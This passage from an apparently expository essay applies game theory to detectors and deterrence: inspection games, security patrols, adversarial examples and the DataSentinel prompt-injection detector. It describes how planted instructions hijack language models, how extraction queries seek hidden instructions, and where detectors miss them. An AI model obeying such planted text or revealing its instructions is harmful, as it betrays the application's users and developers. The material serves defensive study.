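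Even against targeted attacks, randomising between the two classifiers may help only a little. If they disagree on a share Δ of ordinary inputs, and are no more likely to disagree on the attacker's input, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Two classifiers that each get 5% of ordinary inputs wrong can disagree on at most 10% of them, so the attack works at least 95% of the time. The assumption fails on the website, where the rules "flag nobody" and "flag fast visitors" disagree on only 10% of legitimate visits but on every fast visit by an agent, so switching between them helps much more.

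### Repeated tries

If the detector flags a session half the time, an agent that tries five times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. This is a serious problem for the website if the agent needs only one copy of the price list. The original table gives a flagged visit a gain of 0, which is wrong when the agent can come straight back.

The table below shows the detector's loss when the agent needs only one success and its extra tries don't change the number of legitimate visits. The agent picks whichever speed benefits it most.

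| Tries allowed | Loss if the detector flags half of fast visits | Share of fast visits it should flag | Loss at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 71% | 2.71 |
| 5 | 4.38 | 87% | 2.87 |
| 20 | 4.50 | 97% | 2.97 |

With five tries, the original equilibrium rule loses more than the 4 that the defender would lose with no detector. The defender can flag more often, but its loss then approaches the 3 that it would lose by always flagging fast visitors. The benefit of randomising falls from 0.5 with one try to 0.13 with five.

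Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They tested it on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They compared this with a deterministic version that uses the same noise every time. As the attacker resubmitted the same image, the randomised version's accuracy fell below the deterministic version's, even with the 100 noisy copies used in the original defence. The test somewhat favours fixed rules, because an attacker with several tries against one would normally vary the input.

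Fixing the noise usually reduced protection against a single attempt only slightly. Smoothing with five or more copies was about as robust with fixed noise as with random noise, and a second defence was almost unchanged. The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but alternating between three patterns restored it. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, partly because randomness makes a weak defence harder to expose. However, smoothing with fixed noise loses the mathematical guarantee that the randomised version has.

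*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports this advice with a theorem. A defender can draw the random numbers in advance and take a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. With enough draws, this fixed classifier has a loss under attack close to that of the randomised one. This works for defences that use randomness to average out noise, but not for the website, which tosses a coin to keep the agent from knowing which rule it will face. A majority vote over many tosses would either always flag fast visitors or never flag them, giving a loss of 3 or 4.

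To keep its loss at 2.5, the website needs a new coin toss for every visit and some way to stop a flagged agent from trying again, such as blocking its account and making a new one hard to get. Tossing one coin per account and keeping the result would also make retries useless, but an agent that comes back often would learn which of its accounts can go fast and use the medium rate on the others. The agent's average gain would then be 3, and with 0.5 for false alarms the website would lose 3.5, the same as with one coin for the whole year.

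## Deterrence, which a zero-sum game cannot represent

In every version of the website game so far, the agent visits, because the detector's best rule always leaves the agent some rate worth using. Most defenders would prefer that the agent stay away, and they can sometimes deter it by making the expected loss from an attempt greater than the expected gain.

A zero-sum game cannot represent deterrence because its agent gains whatever the defender loses. The agent therefore abstains only if an attempt would leave the defender better off than no attempt. If even a failed attempt harms the defender, for example by requiring an investigation, the agent always attacks. Real agents also lose from failed attempts, so both sides prefer no attempt to a failed one. A zero-sum game rules out this shared preference, because no outcome can be worse than another for both players.

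### Inspection games

According to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), the theory of deterrence by detection began with the analysis of disarmament problems in the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes the classic model, which Dresher published in a 1962 RAND Corporation report. In this model, an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods, and a state bound by a treaty can count the visits and choose when to cheat. With one visit and two periods, the inspector should use the visit in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise save it for the second.

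Dresher's game is zero-sum, and the inspector scores more for catching a cheat than for a period in which nobody cheats. In Maschler's 1966 version, a caught violation is worse for both sides than compliance, because to the inspector it means the inspection regime has failed.

In a single-period example, the defender loses 1 if it inspects, a further 2 if the inspection catches a violation, and 10 if a violation occurs without an inspection. The agent gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 8 if caught.

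| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects | defender loses 1, agent gets 0 | defender loses 3, agent loses 8 |
| Defender doesn't inspect | defender loses 0, agent gets 0 | defender loses 10, agent gains 2 |

Suppose both sides choose at the same time. If the defender inspects with probability p, a violation earns the agent 2(1 − p) − 8p on average, which is zero at p = 0.2. If the agent violates with probability q, the defender loses 1 + 2q on average by inspecting and 10q by not inspecting, and these are equal at q = 0.125. At equilibrium, the defender inspects 20% of the time, the agent violates 12.5% of the time, and the defender loses 1.25 on average. The agent's violations earn it nothing on average, but always complying isn't an equilibrium, because the defender would then stop inspecting and a violation would earn the agent 2.

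### Announcing the inspection rate

If the defender publicly commits to an inspection rate slightly above 20%, a violation has a negative expected payoff, so the agent complies every time. The defender's only loss is then about 0.2, from inspecting. Game theorists call this Stackelberg leadership. The defender inspects about as often as before, but its loss falls by more than four fifths because the agent responds to a rate that it knows won't change.

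(This game is almost zero-sum, but the equivalent zero-sum game leaves out harm that depends only on the agent's choice, which here accounts for the whole difference between 1.25 and 0.2.)

A defender who builds a zero-sum game from its own losses would conclude that it should always inspect instead. An agent that wanted to hurt the defender would violate whether or not it expected an inspection, because violating raises the defender's loss from 1 to 3 with an inspection and from 0 to 10 without one. Always inspecting guarantees a loss of no more than 3. Against the actual agent, which complies, the defender loses 1 under this policy, five times the loss that deterrence requires.

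The extra inspections protect the defender against misjudging the agent. If a violation were worth 3 to the agent instead of 2, an inspection rate just above 20% would no longer deter it, and the defender would lose about 8.6.

| Inspection rate | Loss if the agent complies | Largest gain from violating that it deters | Loss if the agent violates anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| just over 20% | 0.2 | 2 | 8.6 |
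| 50% | 0.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 32 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 1 | any | 3 |

Inspecting half the time lowers the defender's payoff by an extra 0.3, but it still deters the agent if the defender has underestimated the agent's gain by a factor of four. This is much better than either extreme, unless some agents violate regardless of the odds.

Von Stengel proves that in a game with several periods, if the inspector commits to the right probabilities, the other side acts legally while any inspections remain and violates freely once they run out. In a version of Dresher's two-period game, the inspector loses 1 if it misses a violation and 0.5 if it catches one, while the state gains 1 from a missed violation and loses 1 from a caught one. Commitment halves the inspector's average loss, from 2/3 to 1/3. The remaining loss comes from the times when the inspector uses its only visit in the first period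 and the state, having seen this, cheats in the second.

### Ticket inspectors in Munich

Committing to an announced inspection rate doesn't always help the inspector. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fare is 2, the fine is 40 and checking one passenger costs 1. At equilibrium, the operator checks 5% of passengers, 2.5% travel without paying, and the operator nets 1.95 per passenger. If it committed to a rate slightly above 5%, everyone would pay, but after spending about 0.05 per passenger on checks it would still net about 1.95.

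The operator gains nothing from the announcement because it receives both the fares and the fines. At a 5% checking rate, a dodger pays an average of 2 in fines, the same as an honest passenger pays in fares, so the operator has no reason to prefer either. Deterrence is valuable when a violation causes a loss that the penalty doesn't restore, such as the time and trust lost in a break-in.

Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In the model, fines exactly cover the cost of checks at equilibrium, and Avenhaus reports that the actual checking rate was close to the recommended one. He suggests the shortfall arose because habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors and the checks took too little account of differences between passengers and times of day. But the same shortfall would appear if half as many people were dodging as the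 equilibrium predicts, which would be a good outcome. Income from fines can't distinguish the two explanations, because it falls in both cases.

### Deterrence with false alarms

The inspections so far never accuse an innocent party, but detectors do, so deterrence has a greater downside. Suppose the website bans flagged accounts, so the agent gains nothing from a flagged visit and loses F. To make every rate unprofitable, the detector must flag a visit worth g with probability at least g/(g + F). If F is 10, it must flag at least 9% of slow visitors, 17% of medium ones and 29% of fast ones. The table compares deterring every rate with the best announced rule that lets the agent keep using one rate (medium in the first row and slow in the others).

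| Cost of a flag to the agent | Defender's loss if it deters every visit | Defender's loss if it tolerates one rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.21 |

Full deterrence gives the defender a smaller loss once the agent's penalty for being flagged exceeds about 8.6. Most of the loss under full deterrence comes from flagging slow visitors. The figures also assume that the defender still loses only 1 per false alarm, which is a low estimate if each one now bans a legitimate user.

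When a detector has deterred every evading agent, it catches none, and every visitor it flags is legitimate. A manager who judged it by the share of its flags that were correct would switch it off, and the agents would come back.

Sometimes an agent that complies is still subject to the detector, like a student who writes their own essay. False alarms then weaken deterrence directly, because an honest agent can still be accused. Avenhaus includes this in a model of treaty verification, where the inspector can detect more violations by accepting more false alarms. The inspector does best by announcing the lowest false alarm rate at which the state gains nothing by cheating, and the state then complies. If the inspector made no announcement and the false alarm rate were fixed, the state would cheat some of the time.

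In the earlier example, with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 8, a detection rate of 20% was enough to deter evasion. If the detector also flags 5% of those who comply, and a false accusation brings the same penalty as a true one, the required detection rate rises to 24%. For an honest writer whose natural style the detector flags half the time, the required rate is 60%.

### Filters that move first

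*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applies commitment to spam filters. The mail provider chooses a filter's weights, anticipating how the sender will respond. The sender sees the weights and rewrites its messages to lower their scores, but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance from the original message. In the simplest version, where the sender's loss is proportional to the score, the best filter has a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail, because the sender will rewrite the spam.

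They trained several filters on samples of 400 old emails and tested them on later mail from four collections. One filter assumed a sender that wanted to do the provider as much harm as possible. Another assumed a sender that only wanted its mail delivered, with a logistic function for the sender's loss. When the two differed significantly, the second was better in 48 of 57 comparisons. Against a filter from their earlier model, in which both sides choose at the same time, the second filter was better in 16 comparisons and worse in 14. The assumption about the sender's aims mattered far more than the assumption about the order of moves, but the test could show little about the order because the spammers who wrote those emails had never seen any of the filters.

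In *Cyber Games*, Vorobeychik (2013) lets the defender inspect each kind of message with some probability, subject to a limit on total inspections. The attacker's payoff starts at the value of its preferred attack and falls the further it has to depart from that attack and the more likely it is to be inspected. On spam data with a simulated attacker of this kind, the resulting policy improved on the alternatives by nearly 100% in some cases.

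Neither model includes deterrence in the full sense. Brückner and Scheffer's sender can rewrite a message but can't decide not to send it. Vorobeychik's attacker never receives a payoff below zero, so it loses nothing by trying. In both models, a defender can discourage disguise by making it difficult or useless, but neither can represent a spammer who gives up and finds other work.

### Guards and targets

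Security games are the best-known use of commitment against an observant opponent. A defender has too few guards to cover every target, an attacker picks a target, and each side has its own payoffs, which depend on whether that target is guarded. The defender usually commits to a random schedule, assuming the attacker will watch the guards before choosing. That assumption may be wrong, and a defender who can't tell whether the attacker is watching doesn't know whether to solve this game or one in which both sides move simultaneously.

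Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, show that the defender can often use the same schedule whether it announces the schedule first or both sides move at once. If the attacker hits a single target, and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them, then every schedule that is best to announce is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. In the inspection example, the two rates are similarly close, at 20% when both sides move at once and just above 20% when the inspector announces the rate.

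The agreement can fail when guards have to cover fixed groups of targets. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a single guard protects either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants 3 or 4, and the defender would much prefer an attack on 1 to an attack on 2. If the guard always protects 1 and 2, the attacker chooses 2. If the defender announces that the guard will spend half its time at 3 and 4, target 1 becomes attractive enough that the attacker chooses it, and the defender's payoff rises from −2 to 9.5. This can't work without an announcement, because the guard is wasted on targets that nobody attacks. In random games with ten targets and one attack, Korzhyk and colleagues found such disagreements in fewer than 6% of cases.

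They are much more common when the attacker can hit several targets at once, and one of these cases isolates deterrence. The defender loses 11 from an attack on target 1, or 10 if a guard is there, and loses 3 from an attack on target 2 or 3, or nothing if a guard is there. There is one guard, and the attacker hits two targets. If both sides move at the same time, the defender never guards target 1, since a guard saves only 1 there, and the attacker always hits it. The defender loses 12.5 on average. A defender who can commit announces that the guard will be at target 1 two thirds of the time, which makes the other two targets at least as attractive to the attacker. The average loss is then 5, because the guard deters an attack whose damage it could barely reduce.

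Several agencies have adopted schedules of this type, according to An and Tambe's *Game Theory for Security*. ARMOR has randomised road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport since 2007, and IRIS has assigned air marshals to international flights since 2009. The U.S. Coast Guard introduced PROTECT for patrols in Boston in 2011 and then extended it to New York. The Coast Guard reports that PROTECT removed predictable patterns from the Boston patrols and increased visits to the most valuable sites. A team of mock attackers also assessed the patrols.

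These improvements in the schedule don't show whether anyone was deterred. Attacks on ports and airports are so rare that several years without one would have been likely under the old schedules too. Fare evasion is a better test because it happens every day. The Los Angeles Metro had about 300,000 riders a day and lost an estimated $5.6 million a year to evasion. The sheriff's department was testing a system called TRUSTS there and measuring how much revenue its patrols recovered, but An and Tambe give no results from that trial.

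### What makes deterrence work

The agent has to believe the announcement, but the defender has a reason not to follow it. Once everyone complies, each inspection lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the defender is tempted to inspect less. Von Stengel describes a remedy in which the defender uses a "roulette wheel" with a verifiable probability to decide whether to inspect. The temptation is weaker when a detector runs automatically than when an official with a budget orders inspections. The agent still needs some way to learn the odds, though, because secret odds deter only those who guess that they are high.

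A defender who only reacts to the violations it sees can let the agent move first. Leshem's *Commitment versus Flexibility* studies enforcement in which the offender leads and the enforcer responds. In the inspection example, an agent that could commit to violating slightly less than one time in eight would face no inspections, because at that rate the defender does better by not inspecting. The agent would gain about 0.25 on average instead of nothing, and the defender would lose about 1.25.

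The penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. The detection rate needed to deter evasion is g/(g + F), where g is the gain from evading and F is the penalty if caught. With a gain of 2, the required rate is 20% for a penalty of 8 and 2% for a penalty of 98. With no penalty it is 100%. Spam filtering is usually in this position, because the sender loses almost nothing when a message is blocked. Raising the penalty is a good substitute for better detection only if the detector rarely accuses the innocent, because they would suffer the larger penalty too.

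Online, the penalty is often the loss of an account, and its size depends on how easily the agent can get another. Dritsoula and colleagues interpret the cost of detection in their model as the profit from future attacks that an exposed attacker can no longer make. If an account would have earned the agent 8 in future but a replacement costs 0.5, the agent loses only 0.5 from a ban. The detection rate needed to deter a violation worth 2 then rises from 20% to 80%, and the cost of inspections from 0.2 to 0.8. The defender could restore the original penalty by requiring a deposit of 8 for each account, forfeited on detection, but legitimate users would have to pay the deposit too.

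## The assumption that the model contains every option the agent has

The minimax guarantee covers only the options included in the model. The website's detector loses no more than 2.5 on average against an agent that crawls at one of three speeds, because the calculation took its maximum over those three options. If the agent can do something else, the calculation does not bound the loss. A ban or a forfeited deposit has a similar limit, since it deters an agent only from the behaviour that triggers it.

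### A crawl spread over many sessions

Suppose the agent can also gain 5 by copying the whole price list over many slow sessions, which we count together as one visit. The old detector never flags slow visitors, so it loses 5 to the agent. It also loses 0.5 to false alarms, and the total of 5.5 is more than twice the supposed maximum.

Adding the new option to the table and solving the game again barely helps. If the detector flags some share of slow sessions, it avoids 5 times that share in losses but adds 7.2 times that share in false alarms. Flagging medium or fast visitors achieves nothing either, because the agent already does better by crawling slowly than at either of those speeds. The detector's best rule is to flag nobody, which leaves it with a loss of 5.

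No rule based on speed can do better, so the defender has to observe something else. Suppose the website also counts how many prices each account looks up in a week, and only 2% of legitimate users, all of them slow, look up as many as a full copy requires. Flagging accounts that reach that number 60% of the time cuts the gain from the slow crawl to 2 and adds only 0.12 in false alarms. Combined with the old rule for fast visitors, this reduces the loss to 2.62. The improvement lasts only as long as the agent can't easily divide the work among many accounts.

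The guarantee can hold even if the model omits some of the agent's options. If x* is the detector's minimax strategy and V is the value of the game, the bound covers every behaviour y for which L(x*, y) ≤ V, whether or not y was in the model. For example, a slow crawl worth 1.5 would give the detector a loss of 2, including false alarms, and leaving it out would do no harm. The defender needs good reason to think that no omitted option does better against its rule than the options it included.

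Including options in the model that no agent has can also hurt the defender. If the slow crawl were impossible, a defender who had allowed for it would flag nobody and lose 4 to fast visitors.

The agent's real options can differ from the modelled ones because the defender overlooked an option, as with the slow crawl. The defender may also have chosen a mathematically convenient limit that no agent has to respect. Or the model may let the agent change a list of numbers when a real agent has to change a working program or message.

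### Limits chosen for convenience

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found well over fifty papers with rules like those of Mądry and colleagues' worst-case game. In almost all of them, the attacker receives a random image and can change it only by a limited numerical amount. Gilmer and colleagues then looked for real attackers who face such a limit, and sorted the cases by what the attacker has to achieve.

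| What the attacker's input must do | Example |
|---|---|
| look identical to a given original | no convincing example found |
| keep the content of a given original | an illegal stream of a boxing match that has to evade a copyright filter |
| seem ordinary to a person | a recording that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant |
| deliver some content or function | spam, malware |
| nothing beyond fooling the system | a mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

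People who watch an illegal stream don't mind if the uploader has cropped it or filmed it from a television screen, though both changes are far larger than the usual limit. Numerical size is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but changes many pixel values a lot. The papers often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over instead.

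Gilmer and colleagues tested how well a defense holds beyond the limit it was designed for. Mądry and colleagues had trained a network to read handwritten digits despite changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. By 2018 many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit alone and changed only the background, by as much as they liked. The digits were still legible, but the network got none of them right. In another test they drew a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the network. Half the time, they needed six or fewer attempts to cause an error.

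An attacker can even submit unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Training a network to resist small changes to images usually makes this easier, because it raises the error rate on unaltered images. At the error rates in Bunzel's comparison, an attacker who submitted 20 unaltered photographs would find at least one error 73% of the time against the most robust network and 10% of the time against the best ordinary one.

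Whether robust training is worthwhile therefore depends on how often attackers appear and what they do. Co-author Ian Goodfellow took this view in a separate passage, and the paper reproduces an example in which one robust network was a better choice than an ordinary one only if attackers of the modelled type were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Limiting the agent to small changes is still useful. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes resistance to small changes as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. Giving the agent more options can never reduce the minimax loss, so a detector that fails against small changes also fails against any larger set of options that includes them. A shared limit also lets researchers compare methods.

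Language models don't have an equivalent limit. With images, the change has to be small because an error only counts if the picture still shows what it showed before. Replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. But if a language model must never give instructions for building a bomb, any input that produces them counts as an attack, and there is no original input to compare it with. Rando and colleagues add that it isn't always clear which inputs to exclude. For example, asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness.

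If nothing limits which attacks are allowed, a defender can't be sure which ones the maximum in a minimax problem should cover, and in practice trains against known attacks. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people could still find stronger attacks by hand than automated searches could. They discuss the reply that the field has just moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. For scientific work they recommend narrower problems with exact definitions, and they want papers to state whether they aim for security or understanding.

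### Feature values and working programs

Most detectors convert a program or message into a list of numbers, called features, and apply a rule to the list. It is convenient to model the agent as changing those numbers directly. A real agent has to change the program, and Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions that the changed program must meet:

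- **Available changes.** The agent must be able to make the change. It may, for example, be able to add code but not remove any.
- **Preserved function.** The program must still do its damage.
- **Plausibility.** A person who inspects the program must find it ordinary.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive any automatic clean-up that runs before the detector, such as the removal of unused code.

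Meeting these conditions usually alters features that the agent had no wish to alter. If x is the original list of features and δ is the change the agent wants, the new program has features x + δ + η, where Pierazzi and colleagues call η the side-effect features. Suppose a malicious program scores 3 points above the detector's threshold, and some harmless-looking feature would lower its score by 4. On paper, adding that feature gets the program through with a point to spare. But the code that produces the feature might need two supporting components that each raise the score by 0.8. The program then ends up 0.6 above the threshold, and the detector flags it. (These scores are invented.)

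Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if some permitted change to the feature values evades the detector. Such a change guarantees a real attack if the agent can also turn every permitted set of feature values into a working program. Otherwise, there may be no working program with the evasive values. The equivalent condition roughly holds for images, where the agent can set each pixel separately.

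This result helps the defender, because a detector that withstands every permitted change in feature values also withstands every real program. But this holds only if the permitted changes include everything that real programs can do to the features. A model that lets the agent change at most ten features fails this condition if a working change alters fifty. In experiments with about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues used working apps to evade a well-known malware detector. They also evaded a hardened version that spreads its weight over many features, much like the detector of Globerson and Roweis.

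A model can also go wrong by letting the agent change too much. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) reports that detectors hardened against changes in feature values sometimes performed poorly against real attacks. Holding "conserved" features fixed in the model removed much of the problem. These are features that an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. If the modelled agent can switch off a feature that every working attack needs, training tends to reduce the detector's reliance on that feature, although it is the most reliable evidence available. Standard statistical methods for selecting features didn't find the conserved ones, so the defender needs to know how the attacks work. On the website, the conserved feature is the total number of prices looked up, because no crawler can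 copy the list without looking up the prices.

### DataSentinel

The training of DataSentinel, Liu and colleagues' detector of hidden instructions, covers fewer strategies than its formula allows. DataSentinel protects applications that pass outside text to a language model, such as a tool that summarises web pages. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in that text, and the model carries it out instead of the application's task.

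The detector gives a separate language model, the detection model, a secret key and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, and the detector flags it. This method is called known-answer detection. Liu and colleagues improve it by training the detection model to be *more* easily distracted by planted instructions. They write the training as a minimax problem:

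min over g of { average of max over x′ of [ −ℓ(k, g(x′)) − α·ℓ(y, f(x′)) ] + β × average of ℓ(k, g(x)) }.

Here g is the detection model, f is the application's model, k is the key, x is a clean text and x′ is a text with something planted in it. The loss ℓ is small when a model's output is close to the stated target. The first average is over pairs of tasks, one for the application and one for the agent, and the second is over clean texts.

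- **−ℓ(k, g(x′))** is high when the detection model repeats the key despite the planted text, so that the text evades detection. The agent tries to raise this term and the detector tries to lower it.
- **−α·ℓ(y, f(x′))** is high when the application's model produces y, the output the agent wants. Without this term, the simulated agent could evade detection with text that achieves nothing.
- **β·ℓ(k, g(x))** is high when the detection model fails to repeat the key after a clean text, which would be a false alarm.

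Only the first term depends on both sides, so the game is almost zero-sum. Liu and colleagues set the weights α and β to 1.

Training alternates between the two sides for three rounds. Each round draws one of 500 example tasks for the agent and assigns the other 499 to the application. It then searches for planted text that does well against the current detection model, and then adjusts that model in 500 small steps.

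In the formula, the agent can rewrite the entire text for every pair of tasks. That would require a separate search for each pair, so the training uses a fixed layout of the clean text, a connecting string, the agent's instruction and the agent's data. The search covers only the connecting string, takes ten steps per round, and looks for one string to use with all 499 pairs. All 500 tasks are also requests for a summary of no more than ten words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed layout may weaken the simulated agent, and rely on tests to show that the detector works against stronger ones.

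Those tests used seven language tasks, including grammar correction, spam detection and summarisation. Each served as both the application's task and the agent's, which gives 49 combinations. With nine existing attacks, this produced 35,700 contaminated texts. The false negative rate was at most 0.07 in any combination and usually zero. One of 700 clean texts triggered a false alarm.

A harder test used attackers who could rewrite the whole text and knew everything about the detector except the key. On six of the seven application tasks, DataSentinel missed between 0% and 6% of their texts. A version trained on one fixed attack, with no simulated opponent, missed between 16% and 43%. Training against an opponent that searched only over one connecting string therefore seems to have protected against attacks that changed much more than that string.

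The detector missed 87% of attacks on the seventh task. In this task, both the application and the agent wanted the model to judge whether a text was positive or negative, so the agent didn't need to plant an instruction. It could get the answer it wanted by adding more text for the model to judge. Liu and colleagues report this weakness and leave it as an open problem. They also expect false alarms when a legitimate text contains instructions.

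### Later tests of DataSentinel

Other researchers have since tested the detector on inputs unlike those in its training. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 600 queries that try to make an application reveal its developer's hidden instructions. *LongPIBench* (2026) covers long documents such as papers and résumés. *AlignSentinel* (2026) includes direct attacks, in which the hostile instruction comes from the user rather than outside data. *PromptSleuth* (2025) compares detectors on several datasets, including DataSentinel's own. *AlignSentinel* and *PromptSleuth* both propose rival detectors, so their tests may favour their own designs.

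| Test | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, existing attacks | 0 to 0.01 | at most 0.07 |
| *PromptSleuth*, DataSentinel's own collection | 0 | 0 |
| *PromptSleuth*, worst result elsewhere | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| *AlignSentinel*, direct attacks | 0.18 to 0.66 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
| *LongPIBench*, four kinds of long document | 0.54 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.14 where reported |
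| Yang and colleagues, requests for hidden instructions | not measured | 0.62 |

The detector did worst on the direct attacks, where its miss rate and false-alarm rate added up to between 0.84 and 1.09, depending on the subject area. The sum is 1 for a detector that flags hostile and legitimate inputs equally often. On the long documents the detector missed few attacks, but only because it flagged most of the clean documents too. That failure has more to do with legitimate text that differed from the training examples than with the agent's options.

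Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 600 queries that try to extract a model's hidden instructions, and it caught 38.3% of them. They attribute this to a mismatch of tasks, since a request to see the hidden instructions often contains nothing that looks like an attempt to take over the model. In its original tests, DataSentinel had caught every text from one attack that steals hidden instructions. The 600 queries include some from that attack, but also many that people wrote by hand, some of which read like ordinary questions about the conversation. The test contained no legitimate queries, so it can't show whether DataSentinel distinguishes them from extraction attempts.

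At least one later result is favorable. *WAInjectBench* (2025), which tests detectors for programs that browse the web, ranks DataSentinel as one of the two best detectors of planted text, with few false alarms, and attributes this to its minimax training.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic problem, a structural flaw in known-answer detection itself that DataSentinel's extra training makes worse.

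### What a partial model is still worth

No defender can list everything an agent might do, but a detector that blocks the easy options may still make evasion harder. Gilmer and colleagues accept this argument when the model reflects what attackers do. They praise a spam filter designed against deliberate misspellings, a common trick at the time, even though a determined spammer could have got past it. They add that an imperfect malware detector can be useful if it relies on features that are hard to alter.

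In the website example, the argument depends on how much the omitted option lowers the agent's payoff. Suppose spreading the crawl over many slow sessions lowers it somewhat, perhaps because the crawl takes longer, while the defender still loses 5 from the crawl. The table compares having no detector with using the original one, which flags half of fast visitors.

| Agent's cost of spreading the crawl | Loss with no detector | Loss with the original detector |
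|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 5 (agent spreads the crawl) | 5.5 (agent spreads the crawl) |
| between 1 and 3 | 4 (agent goes fast) | 5.5 (agent spreads the crawl) |
| above 3 | 4 (agent goes fast) | 2.5 (agent goes medium or fast) |

If spreading the crawl costs more than 3, the detector works as intended even though its model is incomplete. In the middle row, it raises the agent's costs but leaves the defender worse off. At a cost of 2, for example, the agent nets 3 instead of the 4 it would net with no detector, but it switches to a behaviour that does more damage. To judge whether the detector helps, the defender therefore has to know how much harm agents do after they adapt, not only whether evasion has become harder. A count of blocked attempts doesn't measure that harm because it leaves out the agents that switched to something else.

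A good test would let attackers use methods that the designers hadn't considered. It would record how much effort each success took and how much harm it did, with and without the detector. The random lines of Gilmer and colleagues provide part of this measurement, and the median of six attempts suggests that the trained network added almost nothing to that attacker's effort. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tests detectors of planted instructions on three familiar attacks and then on five unfamiliar ones, and measures how many each detector catches when it flags 1% of harmless inputs. A large drop between the two sets would mean that the detector had mainly learned to recognise particular attacks.

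Some evidence suggests that protection can carry over from a simplified model to real attacks. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared training on unrealistic examples, which no real attacker could produce, with training on realistic ones, which take much more work to generate. In text classification, malware detection and the detection of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic examples could protect against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. A defender who relies on a simplified model therefore still needs some realistic attacks to test it against.

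## What each side knows and how well the agent plays

Minimax models usually assume that both sides know all the payoffs, that the agent knows the detector's rule, and that the agent finds its best response to that rule. A real spammer may not know how much a false alarm harms a mail provider, may know the filter only from a few blocked messages, and may reuse a trick that worked last year.

Dalvi and colleagues used these assumptions but doubted them. They expected each side to have only a rough idea of the other's payoffs. They also called optimal play by the opponent "highly unrealistic" in spam filtering, and wrote that standard game theory offers no guidance when the opponent plays badly. The objection is fair for equilibrium strategies in general, but a minimax strategy doesn't depend on the opponent playing well.

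### Agents that make mistakes

The minimax bound covers every option in the model, including those an agent chooses by mistake or out of habit. If the example website flags fast visitors half the time, it loses an average of 2.17 to an agent that picks one of the three speeds at random, less than the guaranteed maximum of 2.5.

The forecast of the agent's behavior does become inaccurate if the agent makes mistakes. Economists often model imperfect choice with quantal response, in which better options are more likely but worse ones still occur. Suppose the agent chooses each speed with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its average gain. Against the half-and-half rule, it would be slow 16% of the time, medium 42% and fast 42%, whereas the equilibrium forecast is 0%, 75% and 25%. The website's loss would be 2.34. A website that knew exactly how the agent made its mistakes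 would flag 64% of fast visitors, which would reduce the loss only to 2.29.

Minimax play falls further short of what the detector could achieve when agents make the same mistake every time. If every agent ran a crude script that always went fast, flagging all fast visitors would lose 1, while the minimax rule would still lose 2.5. Against agents that adapt, flagging all fast visitors loses 3. If some agents run the script and the rest adapt, flagging all fast visitors beats the minimax rule only when more than a quarter of agents run the script.

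Defences that depend on predicting the agent's choice are more vulnerable when the agent plays imperfectly. In the version of the website where a medium session does damage of 6 but gains the agent only 2, the defender could lower its loss to about 2.5 with a rule that steers the agent to the fast rate. Under that rule, the agent gains 2.04 at the fast rate and 2 at the medium rate, so with quantal response it would choose the medium rate almost as often as the fast one, and the defender would lose about 4.0. With the zero-sum design, the defender loses 3.25 however badly the agent plays.

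Dalvi and colleagues' filter is also of this type, because it is the best reply to one predicted disguise. It therefore relies more on the agent playing optimally than a minimax filter would.

### Learning a filter by testing it

A fixed rule, such as flagging all fast visitors, works better against agents that don't know it, so its value depends on how easily they can learn it.

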